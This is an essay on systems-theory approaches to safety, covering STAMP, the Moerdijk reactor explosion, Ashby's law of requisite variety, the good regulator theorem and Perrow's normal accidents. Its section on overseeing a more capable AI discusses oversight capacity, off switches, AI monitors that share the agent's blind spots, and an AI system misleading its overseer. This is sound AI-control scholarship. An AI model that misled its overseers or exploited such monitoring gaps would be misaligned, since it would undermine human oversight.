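# Systems theory approaches to the safety of complex socio-technical systems, and whether they transfer to advanced AI

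## Why safety belongs to the whole system

Systems theory is the study of how the behaviour of a whole depends on the way its parts interact. Safety engineers who use it treat safety as arising from the interactions among machines, people, organisations and rules, and they look for danger in those interactions as well as in the failure of individual parts. The approach goes back to the 1950s, when American aerospace engineers such as C. O. Miller and Jerome Lederer needed a way to cope with the complexity of military aircraft and ballistic missiles. In Europe, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen later applied similar thinking to human operators and their organisations. Its most prominent advocate today is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) starts from the premise that reliable parts were enough to prevent accidents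 in fairly simple electromechanical systems but are no longer enough in today's systems.

A system is a set of interacting parts that someone has reason to consider together. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, described a complex system as one with "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". He wrote that the whole of such a system is more than the sum of its parts in a practical sense, because even a person who knows every part and the laws by which the parts interact has trouble working out what the whole will do. An emergent property is a property of the whole that comes from the interaction of the parts and can't be inferred from any part alone. Fire is a simple example because it needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition together.

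An analyst must choose the system boundary, the line between the parts under study and their environment, and this choice affects the analysis. Drawing the boundary around the pipes and vessels of a chemical plant leaves out operator training, which the analyst could examine and recommend changing if the boundary included the whole company. A chemical plant is a socio-technical system, meaning that its behaviour depends on people, organisations and rules as well as technology. It also depends on feedback, the information about the state of a process that returns to the person or device controlling it, as a temperature reading returns to a thermostat.

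"Loss" and "hazard" also have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech. A loss is an outcome that those responsible for a system regard as unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked plant or a ruined reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A runaway chemical reaction is therefore a hazard even when nobody is near the reactor. Engineers define hazards this way because they have much more control over the reaction than over who is nearby.

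### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the probability that a part will behave as its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. A manufacturer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench. But the same valve may be harmless in one plant and lethal in another, so we can't judge whether it is safe without knowing the plant, as Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004).

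Her example of a system that was reliable and unsafe is a batch chemical reactor in England, which the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred in the plant. One day a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, and the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle while the reaction heated up. The software and the relief valve both worked as specified, but the valve lifted and the contents of the reactor went into the air.

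Railway signalling supplies the opposite case. In a track circuit, a current runs through the rails and holds the signal at clear; the wheels of a train short the current out, and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a flat battery also cuts the current and also gives a red. Such equipment can fail every week, leaving trains stranded and passengers furious, without sending one train into another. (Even this depends on the rest of the railway. If false reds become so common that staff start waving trains past them, the hazard is back.)

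Measures that improve reliability can also make a system harder to keep safe. Leveson cites flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software, so that an error in one would not bring the aircraft down. Every software problem in those tests came from the part that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

### Accidents as chains of failures

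In the older picture, an accident is the last link in a chain. A part breaks or a person errs, that event causes another, and so on until the loss. Prevention then means making the parts stronger, duplicating them, or putting barriers between one link and the next. Most of the tools that engineers use to do this are fifty to seventy years old, as Leveson notes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026):

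- In a fault tree, engineers start from an unwanted event and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it.
- In FMEA, short for failure modes and effects analysis, they start from each part, list the ways it can fail, and work forwards to the effects.
- In HAZOP, a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a plant's design section by section and asks what would follow from each deviation, such as "no flow" or too much pressure.
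- The Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason introduced, pictures a system's defences as slices with holes in them, and an accident as the moment when the holes line up.

These tools suit systems whose parts wear out or break, and Leveson does not propose abandoning them. HAZOP can also identify hazards that do not involve broken parts, such as a deviation in flow while every component is working. Leveson objects that the chain of events leaves out relevant factors and depends heavily on the analyst's judgment.

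The crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows the second problem. The pilot asked for an approach via a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed the letter R into the flight computer. The computer interpreted R as another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. These events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations for the link between them, including a hurried pilot, a chart that labelled the beacon differently from the computer, an airline that had not warned its crews about duplicate names, and the lack of any world standard for such databases. Each is enough to account for the sequence. The "root cause" is therefore whichever explanation the investigators settle on, and those who want someone to blame tend to stop looking early.

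Software also fits poorly into a model of accidents as chains of failures. It does not wear out, and when it contributes to a loss, it has usually done exactly what its developers intended, in a situation they had not thought through. Leveson has seen many fault trees with a box labelled "Software Fails", which she considers useless because it doesn't identify anything an engineer could prevent.

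### The Moerdijk explosion

Late in the evening of 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the south of the Netherlands. Debris landed up to 800 metres away, and people heard the blast from 20 kilometres. Two contractors suffered bruises and second-degree burns. The fullest account is the Dutch Safety Board's report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015).

The reactor carried out one step in making styrene, the raw material of polystyrene, using small catalyst pellets containing copper, chromium and barium. The pellets lose their effect after some years, and Shell had shut the plant in late May to replace them. Before production could resume, the operators had to circulate ethylbenzene, a highly flammable liquid, through the unit and warm it up. In this type of reactor, the liquid trickles down over the pellets and carries heat away, so any pellets that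 stay dry retain their heat.

Good wetting needs a steady flow of liquid and enough nitrogen to spread it. The designers had calculated a nitrogen flow of 475 kilograms an hour, but the work instructions omitted this figure, and on the night the flow was about 240. Shell later calculated that the job needed about 1,700. The instructions also omitted the designers' warming rate of 30°C an hour, and the crew settled on 50.

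Heating began at 20:56. The temperature seemed to climb too slowly, so at about 21:30 the panel operator added more heat. In the dry patches, at around 90°C, the ethylbenzene began to react with oxygen in the catalyst. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots. As these grew hotter, the ethylbenzene also began to react with the copper oxide in the pellets, which released gas, and from then on the reactions sustained themselves.

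At 22:16 the liquid in a separation vessel, which parts gas from liquid after the reactor, rose above its limit. An automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, the burner that disposes of waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but also trapped the gas. The line had already closed and reopened once that evening. According to the Board's main narrative, the operator had to reopen it by hand and this time did not. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, written for a European Union exercise in 2016 and 2017, quotes another passage of the same report, in which the Board could not explain why the system was not reset after the second alarm. It is therefore unclear how far the line stayed closed because of one man's omission.

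Pressure rose slowly to 7.8 bar by 22:45. The first alarm for high pressure in the vent system came at 22:48:03, and the reactor burst 23 seconds later. The relief valves could not handle such a fast rise because the designers had ruled out a runaway reaction and sized the valves for a milder event. Leveson found that no physical control failed until the vessels ruptured.

Shell had treated ethylbenzene as inert in this process since 1977, when its laboratory heated the liquid to 130°C with the catalyst then in use and found no reaction. The test was sound for that type of catalyst pellet, fully immersed. Shell later adopted the trickling design, in which pellets can run dry, and approved a catalyst from a new supplier. The candidates it tested around 2000 contained less than 0.2 per cent chromium(VI), a strongly oxidising form of chromium, but the batches delivered to Moerdijk for the 2014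 restart contained between 4.0 and 5.0 per cent. The data sheet that came with the pellets listed the new composition, but the supplier did not point out the change because the product still met the agreed specification. Shell assumed in its 2014 risk screening that the new pellets would behave like the old ones, and nobody repeated the test for a reaction with ethylbenzene. KIVI's *Boom what happened*, a report by the Dutch engineers' institute of a talk by a Shell safety engineer, also attributes this omission to the company's belief that the liquid was inert.

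Leveson slightly overstates the case when she writes that everyone believed the reaction impossible. In 2010 a reactor at a sister plant in Nanhai, China, had run away during the same warming step and reached at least 685°C. The operators there suspected that the ethylbenzene was the cause, but Shell's investigators attributed the event to a hydrogen leak and did not follow up the suspicion. The Board gives several reasons why the Nanhai plant did not explode: the crew opened the gas line in time, they could cool the reactors with nitrogen, they had wetted the pellets for six hours before heating, and the central pump had broken down, which cut off the supply of ethylbenzene. The plant that did explode had protection devices in working order.

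### Why "what failed?" is the wrong first question

At Moerdijk, that question leads straight to the operators, who added heat when they should not have, left the vent closed and carried on through alarms. Leveson accepts this, then examines what they knew. Neither the panel operator nor the team leader had ever restarted this unit after a change of catalyst, which happens only once every three or four years. Alarms had sounded all evening, and earlier restarts had also produced unsteady readings. Shell had configured the control system for normal production, so the operators had to control the warming manually, and their instructions did not list the limits that mattered. If Shell had dismissed the crew, their replacements would have had the same instructions and catalyst.

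A defender of the older picture can answer that a flawed design is also a failure and that Shell, as the Board says, failed to follow its own procedure for managing change. But if "failure" covers a mistaken belief from 1977 and a number missing from a work instruction, the word no longer helps an engineer decide where to look. FMEA needs a list of parts and the ways they break, so it would not have covered the belief about ethylbenzene.

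A better objection is that ordinary chemical engineering would have caught this. The Board thinks a basic test would have revealed the reaction, and IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists measured data on reaction hazards first among its lessons from the accident. Shell also didn't make full use of the older tools. It reviewed the unit's design in 1997 with a desk study, although HAZOP was available, and left out the warming phase because everyone considered it harmless. Moerdijk is therefore poor evidence that HAZOP would have missed the danger. The accident still supports, with good evidence, the more limited claim that a plant can enter a hazardous state while its safety devices work as designed, because of what designers, suppliers, instruction writers and operators each assumed about the others' work.

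The usual measures gave no warning either. The site's main indicator of process safety, the number of large leaks per hundred staff, fell from 4.9 in 2011 to 2.7 in 2013, and an internal review for 2013 rated its management of change green. Inspectors thought well of the company. In 2019 a court fined Shell €2.5 million in a ruling that also dealt with a later leak of toxic gas (NL Times, *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion*, 2019).

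A more useful first question is which limits had to hold, and who or what had to enforce them. At Moerdijk, the plant had to prevent runaway reactions. The relief valves were too small to contain one, there were too few sensors to detect one, and the operators had no reason to expect one. Leveson built her accident model, STAMP, around this question. It treats accidents as failures to enforce such limits through control and feedback.

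### When a method transfers

The 1977 test result was correct for immersed pellets and a catalyst low in chromium(VI), but Shell kept relying on it after neither condition held, with harmful results. Safety methods can fail in the same way when they are applied in a new field. A method transfers if the assumptions that made it work still hold there, or if something else can take their place. A good record in aviation or chemicals does not show that a method will transfer, just as decades of uneventful restarts at Moerdijk did not show that the test result still applied.

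Advanced AI is a hard case for that test. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, able to write, program and answer questions on subjects its developers never singled out. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out a task over many steps, choosing actions and taking them through tools such as a web browser or a company's own software. Leveson expects AI in process control to make the work of human supervisors even harder, but the plant around the AI stays familiar. An analyst at Moerdijk could assume that the reactor had one stated purpose and that ethylbenzene behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. An analyst of a general-purpose model would need to check both kinds of assumption.

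## How much variety a controller needs

When we ask which limits had to hold at Moerdijk and who had to enforce them, we assume that the enforcer was able to do so. A controller is a person, organisation or program that acts on a process to keep it within its limits, and some controllers have too few responses for the problems they face. The theory of how many they need comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, worked it out for biologists. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) calls controllers "regulators".

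The variety of a set is the number of different elements in it that an observer can tell apart. A string of twelve letters that uses only a, b and c has a variety of three. Variety depends on the observer, as Ashby shows with a semaphore signaller who can put each of two arms in eight positions. The arms can form 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36.

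Variety is often easier to measure in bits, by taking its logarithm to base 2. A choice between two things has 1 bit of variety, and a pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits. When varieties are independent, their counts multiply, so their bits add. If a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick (3 bits) and his wife can only tell their sex (1 bit), together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes (4 bits).

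### The law of requisite variety

Ashby treats control as a game played on a table. A disturbance determines the row. The controller sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome.

Suppose a clock has only an hour hand. A disturbance can leave the hand at any of the twelve hours, and the controller can then turn it back by zero, one, two or three hours. If the controller always makes the same move, the hand can still finish in twelve different places. The controller can cut this to three by turning the hand back to 12 from 1, 2 or 3, to 4 from 5, 6 or 7, and to 8 from 9, 10 or 11, and by leaving it alone at 12, 4 and 8.

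No plan can leave fewer than three finishing hours. Each move takes different starting hours to different finishing hours, so it can bring the hand to 4 o'clock from only one starting hour. Four moves can therefore bring the hand to the same hour from at most four starting hours, and twelve starting hours need at least 12/4 = 3 finishing hours. By the same argument, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. In bits, the minimum variety of the outcomes is the variety of the disturbances minus that of the controller, which here is 3.58 − 2 = 1.58 bits, or log₂ 3. The controller would need twelve responses to hold the hand at a single hour.

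This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby shortened to "variety can destroy variety". The law is a fact about how a table can be filled in, so it holds for any new machine as long as its conditions are met.

The proof requires that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Many real systems absorb some of the variety by themselves. A tortoise's shell, for example, lets many different bites and blows do little harm, even if the tortoise does nothing. If up to k disturbances can produce the same outcome under the same response, the minimum falls to r/(kc). With k = 2, the clock's minimum would fall from three outcomes to two.

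The controller must also learn of the disturbance and respond before the outcome is settled. A thermostat on a water bath can't detect someone approaching with a cold flask. It reacts only when the temperature drops, so it can never hold the temperature perfectly constant. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* explains that such devices are still useful because small errors do little harm and give warning of large ones. At Moerdijk, the alarm for high pressure in the vent system came too late to help.

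A controller only has to keep the outcome within an acceptable set. If 4, 8 and 12 o'clock are all acceptable, the controller with four moves always succeeds. If any hour from 12 round to 8 is acceptable, it needs only two moves, leaving the hand alone or turning it back three hours from 9, 10 or 11. Under the no-repeats condition, the number of responses times the number of acceptable outcomes must be at least the number of disturbances.

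A second version of the law allows for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which is −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p. Write D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. The no-repeats condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), and the proof is short:

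- H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because both sides equal the joint entropy of D and R.
- By the condition, the right-hand side is at most H(R) + H(E|R), which is the joint entropy of R and E.
- That joint entropy cannot exceed H(R) + H(E).
- So H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The minimum is lowest when the disturbance fully determines the response, because H(R|D) is then zero and the minimum is H(D) − H(R). For twelve equally likely hours, this is again 1.58 bits. If the hand lands on one particular hour half the time and on each of the other eleven equally often, H(D) is only 2.73 bits and the minimum is 0.73 bits. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out that a controller that always responds in the same way has no variety, so it does not remove any of the disturbance's variety.

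The entropy version needs care in safety work because it weights disturbances by how often they occur. An event with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 0.01 bits to the total, even if it would destroy the plant. The plain count gives every disturbance one row, however rare it is.

Neither version takes account of size. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) objects that an organism faces disturbances at many scales, and that the number of its responses does not show whether it has the right ones at each scale. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a heating system must be powerful enough for a blizzard, and that a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless. The paper also distinguishes what a controller can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety). The Moerdijk operators could have turned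 the heat down, but they knew of no reason to do so.

### Does a good controller need a model?

The clock's controller has to know the hour before it can choose a move. Conant and Ashby (1970) stated this kind of dependence as a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, and the title has become a slogan. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that the paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

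The theorem concerns a system whose states each have a fixed probability. The controller responds to the state, perhaps at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a controller optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. They prove that the simplest optimal controller always gives the same response to the same state.

All the responses an optimal controller uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the controller could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall, so it would not be optimal. It can therefore drop all but one of the responses it uses in each state without raising the entropy.

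Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this fixed rule from states to responses. For the clock, the rule is to divide the hour by four and turn the hand back by the remainder. This rule counts as a model of the clock, although it contains nothing anyone would recognise as a picture of a clock. A rule that gives the same response in every state would also count as a model.

The slogan overstates the theorem in other ways. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal controllers are not models, though these are needlessly complicated. Their proof also lets the controller see the state directly, so it does not have to infer it. Finally, an outcome can have low entropy and still be bad. One reader, commenting on a later post about the theorem, gives the example of streets that tend to fill with rubbish. A controller that does nothing gets a very predictable outcome and so qualifies as a good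 regulator. Another reader replied that "good" here meant only good at keeping things regular. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that such a loose definition also covers systems that use no internal model, and that the theorem is therefore no evidence that models are necessary.

In the post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth first gives the controller data about the state instead of the state itself, and replaces low entropy as the goal with high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The simplest optimal controller then behaves as if it had used the data to work out how probable each state is, thrown the data away, and acted on those probabilities. This describes only the controller's behavior, which a big enough lookup table could reproduce.

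Wentworth adds a delay so that the controller has to contain a real model. The controller receives some data, must store whatever it will need, and later receives more data that also determine which task it faces. Storage uses resources, so it keeps as little as it can. If the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states would change the best action in at least one task, the smallest sufficient record contains exactly those probabilities. An outgoing shift at a chemical plant is in roughly this position. It can leave only a short note and doesn't know which fault the next shift will meet, so it has to describe the state of the plant.

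*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* takes this further by allowing for noise in the outcomes as well as imperfect knowledge of the system. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that agents able to adapt when their circumstances change must have learned a causal model of their environment.

These results are a fairly good reason for a controller to hold a model if it must deal with whatever situations arise and performs close to the best possible, but they don't justify a model for a controller that performs one fixed check. Engineers who insist on a process model, a controller's internal picture of what it controls, can argue for it more simply by pointing to accidents such as Moerdijk, where the crew's model was wrong.

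### Coping with too little variety

When disturbances are too varied for a controller's responses to handle, Ashby says one can accept a wider range of outcomes, which he calls a somewhat trivial solution, enlarge the controller, or find that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to because some of them go together. For example, an anti-aircraft gunner has a chance of hitting an aircraft only because it can't jump from one point in the sky to another. If the controller's capacity is fixed and the standard can't be lowered, Ashby thinks finding such a constraint is the only hope.

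Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, applied the law of requisite variety to organisations. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes his approach as attenuating, or reducing, the variety that reaches managers and amplifying, or increasing, the managers' own. Purchasing specifications and monthly summaries both reduce the variety that reaches managers. For example, a specification with a strict limit on chromium(VI) would have kept the 2014 catalyst out of the Moerdijk reactor, and no operator would have needed a response to it. Delegation, training and automatic equipment increase the managers' own variety.

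Attenuation can also remove information that people need. Moerdijk's managers received an improving leak rate, while the operators never received the figure for nitrogen flow. Beer's remedy was the "algedonic" channel (from the Greek for pain and pleasure), which carries severe warnings directly to the people in charge. It works only if they take the warnings seriously, and Shell's investigators did not take the Nanhai operators' suspicion seriously.

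*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) notes that when the environment has too little variety, a controller should try to increase it. A simulator can do this by letting operators practise rare events such as the Moerdijk restart.

Amplification sounds like getting something for nothing, and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* is careful about where the extra comes from. Suppose that a water bath needs correcting a hundred times a day for a year, up or down each time. That is 36,500 decisions of one bit. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits' worth of choices, the builder has multiplied his effort about 36 times. The thermostat gets the remaining information from the water. In another example, twenty men can't keep two thousand rooms at a steady temperature by hand, but they may be able to maintain two thousand air-conditioners. The law forbids direct magnification,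 much as the conservation of energy does, but a small controller can still build a larger one. (Ashby also claims that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "1 man-power, and no more", which seems hard to square with this unless it refers only to what Hitler did in person.)

In "The Architecture of Complexity", Herbert Simon explained why large systems are often manageable. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take far longer to affect one another. One can therefore treat each room separately over a short time, and needs only the average temperature of its neighbours over a long one.

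Control is much easier when the parts of a system can be handled separately. If ten parts each face twelve possible disturbances, a single central controller may have to distinguish 12¹⁰ combinations, about 62 billion, while ten local controllers need only twelve responses each. Ashby's law of requisite variety still holds, because together the local controllers can produce all 62 billion combinations. Ashby makes a similar point about finding the right setting for a machine with 50 inputs of 25 values each. There are about 10⁷⁰ joint settings, but 1,250 trials are enough if each input can be set and checked separately. Both methods fail where the parts strongly affect one another.

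### Overseeing a more capable AI

Telukunta and colleagues use the law to argue that people cannot supervise AI agents without help. The variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with their number, their tools and their freedom to act, while human capacity stays fixed, so unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". One can extend the argument from numbers to capability:

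1. A controller can keep outcomes acceptable only if its responses match the variety of the disturbances.
2. For someone overseeing an AI system, the system's behaviour is the disturbance.
3. A more capable AI system can behave in more ways than a less capable overseer can distinguish or answer.
4. Therefore a less capable overseer cannot keep the outcomes acceptable.

The formula that Telukunta and colleagues offer in support doesn't help. With A for the agents' behaviour and O for the overseer's, they require H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O). This is true of any two variables, because the right-hand side is the information they have in common, which can't exceed the information in either one. Even an overseer who never does anything meets the requirement, since both sides are then zero.

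The verbal argument is stronger, but it leaves out two of Ashby's conditions. An overseer doesn't have to match every internal state of an AI system, or even every action, if most of them make no difference to the outcomes that matter. Chin and colleagues go further, arguing that people might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling AI systems at all. The no-repeats condition can fail too. A working off switch, pressed in time, stops the system whatever plan it is carrying out, so one response produces the same outcome for a huge number of disturbances.

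Nobody wants a system that is always off, so the overseer has to know when to press the off switch. That decision is only one bit of variety, but it may be extremely hard to get right, as it is when someone must decide whether a long program contains a hidden back door. It is harder still if the AI system is misleading its overseer. The law of requisite variety specifies how many responses a controller needs, but doesn't account for how hard it is to choose among them. An overseer can therefore have all the variety the law requires and still fail because the AI system is more capable.

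Capability is also different from variety. A device that prints random digits has enormous variety and no skill, while a strong chess program may play fewer different moves than a beginner because it rejects the bad ones. But skill does help an opponent find a disturbance that the controller has no good response to. If one disturbance in a thousand is of this kind, random disturbances will include it about once in a thousand times, but a capable adversary can produce it every time.

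Developers can also reduce the variety an overseer faces by limiting the actions an agent can take. An agent that chooses among 100 actions at each of five steps has 10¹⁰ possible sequences, or 33 bits. With ten permitted actions it has 10⁵, or 17 bits. Such limits are worth having, but even a short list of permissions can allow almost anything if it includes "send an email" and "run a program". Tight limits also make an agent less useful, since much of its usefulness comes from the variety of things it can do.

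The overseer's capacity can also grow. Telukunta and colleagues propose the condition V(human) × G ≥ V(agents), where V is variety and G is the gain from automatic sorting of cases, summaries, escalation and supervision by other AI systems. The condition must hold even at the busiest moment, and it gets harder to meet as a company deploys more agents, because the possible interactions between them multiply. Such amplification is Ashby's two-stage control, and his law doesn't rule it out. But an amplifier adds useful variety only if it preserves the distinctions that matter. Someone also has to check any AI monitor, which may miss the same things as the agent if both are built on the same model.

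The paper says companies should treat any shortfall in this condition as a bar to deployment, but it is hard to see how a company would calculate the shortfall. The variety of an agent's behaviour depends on which differences the analyst counts, just as the semaphore can be counted as having 64 positions or 36, and the paper gives no standard way to decide.

The law gives firmer answers where one can measure the flow of information. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. He gets his information from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety is ten million, so he cannot answer every manoeuvre, however clever he is. A person who tries to read and judge everything that thousands of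 AI agents do is in the same position. But ten signallers may be enough if the general only has to stop the enemy from crossing one bridge.

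## Whether complex, tightly coupled systems must have accidents

Ashby's law gives the number of responses a controller needs for a known set of disturbances. In many plants nobody can list the disturbances, because small faults combine in ways no one has thought of. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will therefore have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He wanted society to redesign or scale back the most dangerous of these technologies and to abandon some.

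His argument depends on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot see or understand at the time. A fault on an assembly line does little more than hold up the later stations, but a chemical plant may use waste heat from one step to warm an earlier one, so trouble can appear far from its cause. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) lists other sources of complexity, including parts that serve several functions, feedback loops, instruments that measure only indirectly, and processes that people don't fully understand.

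In a tightly coupled system, events in one part quickly affect others, with little slack or time to intervene. Steps can't be delayed or reordered, and there is usually only one way to reach the goal. The only spare capacity is what designers planned.

Perrow combined the two properties in a grid with four cells. A nuclear power plant is complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but "linear", his word for the opposite of complex. If it breaks, the damage spreads at once, but it is easy to see why. A university is complex because its departments affect one another in unplanned ways, but loosely coupled because another teacher can take over a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Assembly-line manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled.

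Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are the most prone to what Perrow calls normal accidents, or system accidents. In these accidents, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way nobody foresaw. The interaction defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators, and tight coupling lets the damage spread before they can work out what is happening. He calls these accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. Most accidents, even in nuclear plants, are what he calls component failure accidents, which better work could prevent.

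### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The accident began when pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves in their pipes closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A recently added light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

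Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Steam formed in the cooling system and pushed water up into the pressuriser, a tank whose level the operators used to judge how much water the reactor held. They had been trained to avoid overfilling it, so they cut back the emergency cooling. More than half the core melted. Then someone who had just arrived worked out that the relief valve might be open, and the crew shut another valve in the same pipe. Without this, according to *Accidents, Normal*, the whole core could have melted and released a great deal of radioactivity.

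Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The fourth was in the new safety device. He argues that the operators could easily have dealt with any one failure alone, and that it was unfair to blame them for doing what their training required.

Three Mile Island doesn't fit Perrow's theory well. In an article for The Montreal Review (2012), he defines a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe". Yet he also writes that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. In 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had cut back the emergency cooling too. A company that studied near misses at similar plants could have warned its crews. Perrow replies that an accident would have happened eventually even if everyone had tried, but this is the claim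 in dispute, and an accident at a company where people apparently didn't try very hard can't settle it.

He also doesn't count most of the famous disasters as normal accidents. Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill involved large, avoidable mistakes, and he later said that Fukushima was not a normal accident either. Moerdijk probably wasn't one, if the Dutch Safety Board is right that a basic test would have revealed the reaction. So even if the theory is correct, it accounts for few of the worst industrial accidents.

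### How safeguards can backfire

Engineers often protect against an unreliable part by adding a backup. If two communication lines each fail independently on one day in a thousand, both will be down on one day in a million. But if they share a power supply that fails on one day in ten thousand, both will be down about a hundred times as often, and a third line on the same supply would barely help.

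In 1961 the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber force lost contact with NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the supposedly independent communication routes between them all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the country started their engines. A B-52 circling near the radar station at Thule, in Greenland, then reported that no attack had taken place.

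Backups also add parts that can interact, and they encourage people to take risks. Before Challenger's last flight in 1986, NASA managers counted on a second rubber seal to hold if the first one failed in the cold, but the two failures were not independent. The managers had also grown used to damaged seals, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. At Chernobyl, the test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

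Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems also need two incompatible kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole plant. But complexity requires local control, because only the people near the machinery are likely to understand an odd combination of small faults. *Accidents, Normal* describes combining the two as difficult and perhaps impossible. Perrow saw no clear solution except massive redesign, which reduces efficiency. His example is Canada's CANDU reactors, which are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient.

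### Organisations that rarely have accidents

In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work but had few accidents. They were Todd La Porte, a political scientist, Karlene Roberts, a psychologist, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control, and the electricity grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, and later added the company's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon.

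Aircraft carriers were the most surprising case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations with young and largely inexperienced crews, on ships where half the officers left each year. The crews nevertheless made very few serious errors.

The researchers attributed such records to leaders who consistently put safety first, crews who trained constantly, people who treated near misses as warnings, and the practice of often having several people check the same thing. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma about control, because it shows that a strict chain of command can still leave urgent decisions to whoever sees the danger. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe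 later turned this research into five maxims for managers, which Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists as paying attention to weak signals, avoiding extreme simplification, staying close to operations, maintaining resilience and deferring to expertise.

The Navy's safety record improved, from 776 aircraft lost in 1954 to seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. But these figures can't show how much good organisation contributed, because the Navy also had far fewer aircraft to lose by 2015 and had introduced angled flight decks and mirrors that guide pilots as they land.

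*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) objects that the Berkeley group chose organisations because they had good records. Such a selection can't show that the organisations' practices caused their records, since less safe organisations may have had the same practices. The paper also argues that the practices depended on unusual conditions.

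One condition was stable, well-understood technology. La Porte and a colleague had written that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Carriers had changed in only a few major ways in about 75 years. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30, which had led to crowded skies. Rochlin and his colleagues called the carriers' environment the least stable of those they studied, but this instability came largely from the sea and crew turnover, and new officers still found much the same equipment when they came aboard.

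Safety also rarely conflicted with other goals, because the researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In wartime, a carrier may have to launch aircraft anyway.

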